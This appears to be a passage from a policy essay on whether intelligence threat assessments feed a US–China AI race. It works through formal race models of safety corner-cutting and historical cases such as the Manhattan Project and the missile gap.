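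Secrecy often keeps a threat estimate from the people best placed to spot its mistakes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation requires. In another, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord was writing about weapon secrets rather than intelligence estimates, but his example suggests that secrecy could exclude critics at home without keeping the estimate from a rival.

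Outsiders can still check a good deal about AI, because much of the evidence is public. They can read the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, which is about spreading AI through industry and, as Transformer notes, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. They can also look for signs that Beijing is centralizing computing power, as it would need to do for a large state-led AGI project. So far they haven't seen a concerted move to do so. An official who cited secret evidence of a crash programme would have to explain why there was so little public evidence of it.

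### Who quotes it

A lot of evidence shows people using the Chinese threat selectively to get what they want, but most of it is about companies and politicians, and very little of what they say depends on intelligence reports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use the language of national security strategically to weaken regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America should beat China by innovating faster and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, opponents warned that it would help China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, Transformer reports, and the company used the rivalry to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright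 restrictions on training data.

Intelligence officials can stretch a fact too. In October prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in one of its offices. Clayton said that the case underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", Frudd reports. He reasoned that people will go to great lengths to take America's lead or at least stay close to it. That may be true, but it is a reason to search the offices and has little bearing on how fast anyone should build AI. Clayton also runs the task force, so he can pick out the alarming part himself.

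Leaders can also ignore alarming claims that conflict with what they want. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. An official who thinks this has much less reason to keep chips from China, whatever analysts tell him.

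### How the rival answers

Chinese leaders presumably can't read most American classified estimates, so they have to react to what they can see, such as budgets, export controls and speeches. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that the more the West treats AI as a contest with one winner, the more China feels it has to speed up, and China's efforts then seem to justify the West's. For example, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry.

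The export limits look like retaliation, but the fund is weaker evidence of a reaction. It was China's third such fund in a decade, and the government had set up the first two in 2014 and 2019, well before the chip controls of October 2022. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, so the new fund was not simply a response to the controls. The controls probably made that goal more urgent, and Phenomenal World (2025) considers them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

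Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said at one of the meetings that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how American language could strengthen opponents of guardrails in China, which might matter more than whether Chinese leaders feel insulted.

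The process becomes a feedback loop if American analysts then report the chip fund as new evidence of Chinese ambition without mentioning the controls. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why officials make this mistake. They know they mean no harm and assume the other side knows it too, so they can think of no innocent reason for a hostile reaction.

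Analysts can interrupt the loop by keeping track of what their own government did first. The 2026 assessment did this in general terms for America's lead in AI. Doing it for a particular Chinese decision would be harder, because analysts might have to tell the president that his own policy had caused it.

### When firmness provokes and when weakness invites attack

The security dilemma, which the 2026 assessment predicted in space, underlies the last two steps. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself, and none can be sure what a neighbour's new forces are for. Two states can both spend heavily on weapons without becoming any safer, even if neither wanted a fight.

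Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for defence look like weapons for attack. The second condition is a particular problem with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. An analyst can't tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre whether the machines inside are designing drugs or cyberattacks.

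Whether AI favours the attacker is less clear. Some analysts fear that it could find a country's hidden submarines and missile launchers, making a disarming first strike possible. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks that decoys, randomization and other countermeasures would prevent this. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent might attack even if the danger is imaginary.

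Jervis thought only some conflicts were security dilemmas, and he contrasted two models of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, and firmness by one frightens the other. Many historians have explained the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and takes concessions as weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. The models imply opposite policies, so the same threat assessment can be harmful under one and useful under the other.

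| | The rival mainly wants safety (spiral model) | The rival wants to dominate (deterrence model) |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment leads to a firm response | The rival feels threatened and builds up, so the assessment did harm | The rival holds back, so the assessment was useful |
| Leaders ignore the assessment | Tension stays lower | The rival pushes further and meets little resistance |

The 2025 assessment says that China wants to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. If Chinese leaders want this mostly for economic growth and to avoid depending on foreigners, harsh American measures will convince them that dependence is dangerous, and they will hurry. If they want it so that they can coerce Taiwan, the same measures may give the United States valuable time. The analysts could have written the same sentence in either case, so the effect of the measures depends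 on China's intent, which the analysts know least about.

The two models cover the dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war. Rendall and his colleagues add a third, that a country that races might lose control of its own AI. In the deterrence model, a firm response should make a country safer if it has judged its rival correctly. With AI, this also depends on what the response is. A government can protect its laboratories from theft without adding much to the risk of an accident, but telling them to train more powerful systems sooner increases that risk, even if the government is right about its rival.

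### Does talk of a race make itself true?

Researchers warned before ChatGPT's release that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both a race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the narrative partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

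Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. His later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He fears that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, leading people to act in ways that make it true.

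The claim that the race is a fiction is in tension with the claim that talking about it will make it real. Americans have feared losing an AI race to China since 2017, when Beijing published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. If race talk were a powerful cause of racing, nine years of it should have had some effect by now. Yet the people who warn of this effect still find that China isn't racing to superintelligence, which suggests that race talk leads to racing slowly, if at all.

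They can reply that Washington didn't impose its sweeping chip controls until October 2022, and that Chinese companies that can't get enough chips might be unable to race even if they wanted to. The effect could also be starting now. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That sounds more like keeping an option open than racing, but it is worth watching.

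The three publications that agree about China also aren't three separate findings. The Transformer article draws on a study that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and his colleagues cite both that study and his earlier work. The overlap doesn't make any of them wrong, and others can read the public documents they describe.

Others reply that the rivalry is real however people describe it. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would give it time to spend on safety. This would work only if the United States got far ahead without provoking an attack and then used the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use it that way.

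Part of this disagreement is about what the countries are competing for. China can compete fiercely to put AI into factories and sell it abroad without trying to be first to superintelligence, so an American official who says "we are in a race with China" may be right about exports but wrong about AGI.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the term "arms race" doesn't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and military spending on it was too small a share of defence budgets. Later figures mostly support him. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but that was still only about 0.2% of its total request. An article in Lawfare adds that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line.

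Scharre still worried that militaries would rush unsafe systems into use for fear of falling behind. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military uses of AI. If intelligence assessments feed an arms race, it is most likely to be in those military uses.

### Companies can race without any help

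The main rival explanation is that commercial competition and rapid progress would have produced the race anyway. The leading American laboratories compete for customers, staff and investment. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that this kind of pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Funding levels also suggest that the main contest is among American companies. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing.

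Progress in AI could easily have caused both the race and the intelligence agencies' interest in AI. The order of events fits this explanation well, since AI got its own section in the agencies' annual assessment in 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. A single product can also have the effect that critics expect of a threat assessment. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

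Commercial competition doesn't explain the export controls, though. They cost American chipmakers sales, and Nvidia has called them "misguided". Their main architects included Jason Matheny, who had worked for the National Security Commission on AI and had earlier run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. People who thought in terms of national security were clearly important here, but that doesn't show that an intelligence estimate was.

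Several kinds of evidence could help separate the explanations. If budgets and secrecy tend to rise sharply after new assessments, even when no important model has just come out, that would support the six steps. If they rise after product releases instead, the assessments probably matter little. Chinese records would be even more useful, because they might show whether officials justified faster AI programmes by citing American security measures or growth and profits. Researchers could also study technologies that agencies describe as threats but few companies want to sell, because a spiral there would be hard to explain by commerce.

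Experiments can test whether the way people hear about AI changes what they support. For their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned members of the public to read different messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. But public opinion is only part of what matters, since a small number of officials decide on export controls and classification. A closer test would give two groups of officials the same facts about Chinese AI, presented to one group as a threat assessment and to the other as an economic briefing, and ask what they would do.

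The most direct evidence would be the drafts. Historians could compare what the analysts first wrote with what the president heard and what he then said in public, and see where a 10% chance began to be described as a certainty. But the American government often keeps such papers classified for 25 years or more.

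## Does knowing more about a rival make a technology race safer?

Accurate, open estimates of a rival sometimes calm a race that exaggerated, secret ones can feed. But in several formal models of technology races, rivals who know exactly how capable the other side is take bigger risks than rivals who have to guess. The effect depends on what rivals learn about each other and whether they can respond to it.

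### How a race makes teams cut corners

The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

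A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the other's by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the trailing team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by taking more risk. At best, winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's safe win. It therefore undercuts the leader only if

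s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it goes up to this limit:

s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Under it, a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, and one who is ahead by at least e can take all of them.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader chooses s = 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.5, the risk is 60%, and if it rises to 1, the risk is 80%. Each team's capability is the same in all three cases, and the same team wins.

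### Two things an assessment can change

Threat assessments usually cover a rival's capability and intent. In this formula, an estimate of the rival's capability changes what the leader believes about Δ, and a judgement about what the rival would do if it won changes e.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the lead exactly, so their model doesn't cover mistaken estimates, but the formula gives an idea of their effect. Suppose e is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.2. A leader who knows this chooses s = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk. A leader who believes the lead is only 0.1 chooses s = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk. The extra risk gains it nothing, because it would have won anyway.

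If the same leader instead overestimates its lead as 0.5, it takes every precaution, and a trailing team that sees this can win with a safety level just below 0.8. The risk of disaster falls to about 20%, but the leader loses. A smaller overestimate can make it lose and also raise the risk, which is a little over 70% if it thinks its lead is 0.25. The leader always loses the race when it overestimates its lead, but everyone shares the harm when it underestimates it. That gives its analysts another reason to overstate what the rival can do.

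The effect of enmity depends on which team feels it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but the limit Δ/e comes entirely from the trailing team's decision about whether to undercut. If the United States is ahead, an assessment that makes Americans dread a Chinese victory changes nothing in this model by itself. It raises the risk if it also convinces American leaders that their Chinese counterparts are desperate enough to gamble, or if the resulting policies give the Chinese more reason to dread an American victory, as the spiral model predicts. An assessment written in the trailing country has a more direct effect, because that country's dread determines how safe the leader can be before the trailing team would undercut it.

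The size of e also depends on the referent object. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive will think a rival's safe win is far better than a disaster, so e is small. Someone who thinks the nation's survival is at stake may put e close to 1. So in this model, national securitization tends to raise the risk, and treating AI as a danger to all of humanity tends to lower it, even if nobody's capability changes. But if a rival would use AI to enslave everyone else, its victory might be nearly as bad as a disaster. A high e could then be justified, and it could be reasonable to accept a large risk to prevent that victory.

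### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, everyone knows everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, where a large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

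| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row. If a team can't tell whether it is ahead or behind, cutting back on safety only slightly raises its chance of winning, and it may be doing so in a race it would have won anyway.

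A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. A weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take big risks if they are close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when capability matters a lot. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row, public knowledge can be safer, because a team that knows it is well ahead doesn't need to cut corners out of fear.

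The researchers call this "the curse of too much information", but it is a limited argument against intelligence work. A government knows its own capability whether or not it spies, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. In 2013 the researchers thought total ignorance was close to reality, because AI developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish their models' scores on shared tests. The last column also assumes that each side knows the other's capability exactly, while spying usually gives one side partial knowledge. The curse therefore applies better to published test results than to secret estimates.

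The number of teams also matters. If they know nothing, n teams each choose a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams run no risk and five teams run a 60% risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

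Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. This doesn't necessarily support creating national champions, because enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) have equal weight in the formula. A government that cut the number of teams from four to two but doubled the enmity between them would gain nothing. When teams know only their own capability, having more of them can even be safer if skill matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks.

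### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and as before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

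1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 10, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and when m is 50, it gives more than 99%. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

Luck reduces the benefit of cutting corners on safety. If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. When e is 0.5, both are fully safe at m = 4, but each runs an 80% risk at m = 20. Without luck, neither would take any precautions. Luck also makes the leader's own enmity matter, because the leader can lose.

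Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Disclosure makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. When decisiveness (m) is low, a small advantage doesn't settle the race, so even close rivals have little reason to cut corners on safety, and disclosure does more good than harm. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer when m rises above about 6. Even above that point, the harm from disclosure may be small. For the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas, which describe a race without luck, give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

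They conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that privacy is safer in the final stages or in a well-understood field. The atomic bomb is one of their examples of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans were much more certain that a bomb would work. They hid their research, spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But by then the United States was also at war with Germany, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

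Their example of close rivals with public knowledge is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given the American one low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he sped up the American programme, which had a failed launch in December and a successful one in January. This fits the model, but it doesn't test it, because the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model.

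An assessment can also change how decisive leaders think a lead in AI would be. The 2026 American threat assessment described leadership in AI as a "first-mover advantage". If leaders take this to mean that a small lead will settle the contest, they have more reason to cut corners, whatever they believe about China's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can increase risk in this way.

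### What survives when the assumptions change

The model so far understates the risk of a race because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, both sides test and release systems during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, the risk rises, because each side's precautions slow only itself but part of the benefit goes to its rival. If the states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 0.9, giving both sides' safety equal weight can lower the level of safety they choose by as much as 45%.

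The models also assume that making a system safer always slows its development, but a government will often deploy a system sooner if it trusts the system to work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. Hatz summarises one of its results as showing that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems.

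A bigger lead doesn't always make a race safer either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford's team found that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, probably because a state that can't bear to lose and has no safe way to win may gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people behave like this too. Pairs of participants played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round, and took less care when they fell behind. Both players saw the same information, so accurate knowledge didn't prevent this. The participants were playing a game and had no country to protect, but the result is a reason to be careful about telling a government that it is losing.

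Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study an agreement under which whoever builds transformative AI would share extraordinary profits. Such an agreement would make losing less bad, which means lower enmity (e). The claim that enmity makes races more dangerous is well supported as long as rivals can't respond to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes states choose more safety, whatever they know about each other's capabilities.

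### When rivals can see each other stop

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't make a deal. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends once both have stopped. If the danger is great enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. When each can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

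Delays in learning what a rival is doing can undo this. In their worked example, the firms have a 63% chance of disaster in each period that they keep racing. Racing forever is still an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing course alone) if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

More knowledge prevents a disaster here but could cause one in the 2013 model, because the rivals learn different things. In the 2013 model, a team that knows how capable its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. Here, a firm that learns its rival has stopped knows it can stop too without losing to that rival.

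Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would gladly have stopped together. Clayton's argument against a pause rests on a similar suspicion, that other countries would carry on. An assessment that overstated a rival's determination could therefore do harm even if it described the rival's capabilities accurately.

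When trust is low, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms may both stop immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped has become cheap and neither firm will stop without it. If news arrives even faster, a firm can afford to stop first. (So little trust is enough only because the technology in the example is so dangerous.)

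*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk above the threshold is low, the firms race no matter how much they know about each other. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even when each hides its newest models.

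Between these extremes, whether restraint can last depends on secrecy, because a firm that hides its progress can pull ahead before its rival reacts. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that hides its work for a year can gain a lead worth six months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay before a rival reacts by letting in embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's unreleased models.

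In both of these models, firms usually have more reason to hold back when they learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. An assessment of the shared hazard could therefore slow a race, even though an assessment of the rival might speed it up. The exception is when systems remain dangerous after everyone stops building new ones. Fudenberg and Koh find that higher background risk then prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

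Greater rivalry can also reduce risk. In the worked example from *Racing to Ruin*, endless racing becomes an equilibrium when news takes more than 15 periods to arrive. Doubling the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits raises that limit to 20, because both firms then have more reason to end the race. This damage is the nearest equivalent to enmity in the model, though the two aren't quite the same.

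Rivals who can bargain have another use for information about each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. The states would need a good estimate of the gap to know whether a deal was possible, but if no deal was available, the same estimate could lead them to cut corners on safety.

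*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster, so even if it were certain to win, racing would be worth only 85% as much as a safe victory. If coming second to a careful rival were worth more than 85% of a safe victory, the country would do better to come second than to win by racing.

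Restraint of this kind requires each side to see what the other is doing. An agency that secretly learns a rival has slowed down can reassure its own government, but the rival will keep to the slower pace only if it can see that government slow down too. Satellites let each superpower count the other's missiles during the Cold War, but they can't show whether a company has stopped improving an unreleased model.

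## What did intelligence estimates do in earlier arms races?

In the models, rivals either know each other's capabilities or know that they don't, but in real arms races governments have often been sure of something false. At least twice in the twentieth century, Americans rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly thought a dictatorship was ahead of them. But accurate intelligence later helped the superpowers limit their missiles. In each case, it is hard to tell whether the estimate changed what a government did, because governments usually have several reasons to build a weapon and tend to mention the most frightening one.

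### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that new research on uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The worry was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, Germany had excellent physicists, and outsiders knew little about what those physicists were doing.

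In June 1942, German leaders decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, explains that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of raw materials and workers. Roosevelt had approved the American programme in October 1941, so the United States was not racing anyone for most of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of the country's GDP at its peak.

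Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks the mistaken fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. That is possible, but Roosevelt had also received an estimate from a committee of British scientists, who concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. A government about to fight both Japan and Germany had reason to want such a weapon whether or not Germany was building one. Fear of a German bomb better explains why Szilard and his colleagues asked for the project, and why many scientists joined it, than why the government paid for it.

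The project's last year is stronger evidence. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told the others why. No other scientist left for this reason, although some also knew there was no German programme. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. The project continued without a German threat because it had gained other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

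### Four missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik with a similar rocket. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA forecast in late 1957 that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force forecast 500.

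By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts of Soviet missile launchers, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter 2011), compares that month's forecast with analysts' later count of the launchers that had existed.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
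| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The agencies disagreed mostly about how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy in the future. In August 1960 most of them thought the Soviets had only about ten in place. But the Soviets kept testing their first model, the SS-6, and analysts inferred intent from capability, assuming that a country that kept testing a missile meant to deploy a lot of them. The SS-6 was a poor weapon. It needed huge support facilities, and its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for something better. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, so a lack of evidence wasn't the only problem.

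The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He wanted the American assessment to be too high, whereas the usual worry about threat assessments is that they frighten the rival.

The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. In June 1961 the Air Force thought the Soviets had at least 120 ICBMs, and the Army and Navy thought they had "a few". The lower estimate turned out to be right. Intelligence officers leaned towards whatever would help their own service's budget, so they didn't all lean towards alarm.

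Some analysts had noticed the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force. By April 1960 a working group had looked at about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who helped run the CIA's missile task force, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American spy planes hadn't covered the whole country. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the agencies were trying to prove a negative, which they could do only by photographing every place where the missiles might be. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights.

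Satellite photographs settled the dispute over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the US State Department has since published. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

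Belfield and *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) both repeat the claim in Ellsberg's memoir that a 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs. The declassified estimates put it at 50 to 100 in June and 10 to 25 in September, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. There was no missile gap either way, but officials in 1961 were less certain of this than Ellsberg's account suggests.

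### Why the Americans kept building

If a false estimate drove the American build-up, correcting that estimate should have slowed it. In early 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters that the Russians probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. But in March President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast.

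McNamara's own plan is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the gap was to blame. In September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, but recommended that the United States increase its total of ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. The plan included 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles, and the United States had exactly those numbers in 1967.

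He had based the number of missiles on a list of targets. For 1967 he counted between 1,350 and 2,200 targets in the Soviet Union, including bomber bases, air defences and 200 targets in cities and industry. Only some were missile sites, so a small Soviet missile force did little to shorten the list. He also wanted enough missiles to carry out the plan after a surprise attack, even if many of them failed.

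In 1967 McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His earlier draft only partly supports this. In it, he expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, and analysts later put the number of launchers at 205 to 235, according to records published by the US State Department. He had a roughly accurate forecast and built the missiles anyway, partly in case it was wrong.

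The missile gap can't have started the American ICBM programme either. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the Atlas missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and it became operational in September 1959, before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. Belfield suggests the false alarm brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. Five years seems too long for development, though fear of the gap probably made the force larger and sped up its construction.

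The false estimate may also have kept affecting policy after analysts dropped it. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the Kennedy advisers who reviewed McNamara's plan thought it provided more missiles than the military needed, especially in light of the new intelligence. But they also warned that the government might have to change "a fairly widespread national attitude" that security required ever more missiles and airpower. Kennedy had encouraged that attitude during the 1960 campaign by saying that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. His opponent, Richard Nixon, didn't refute him because doing so could have exposed American spying, according to the National Park Service, which looks after a former Minuteman site.

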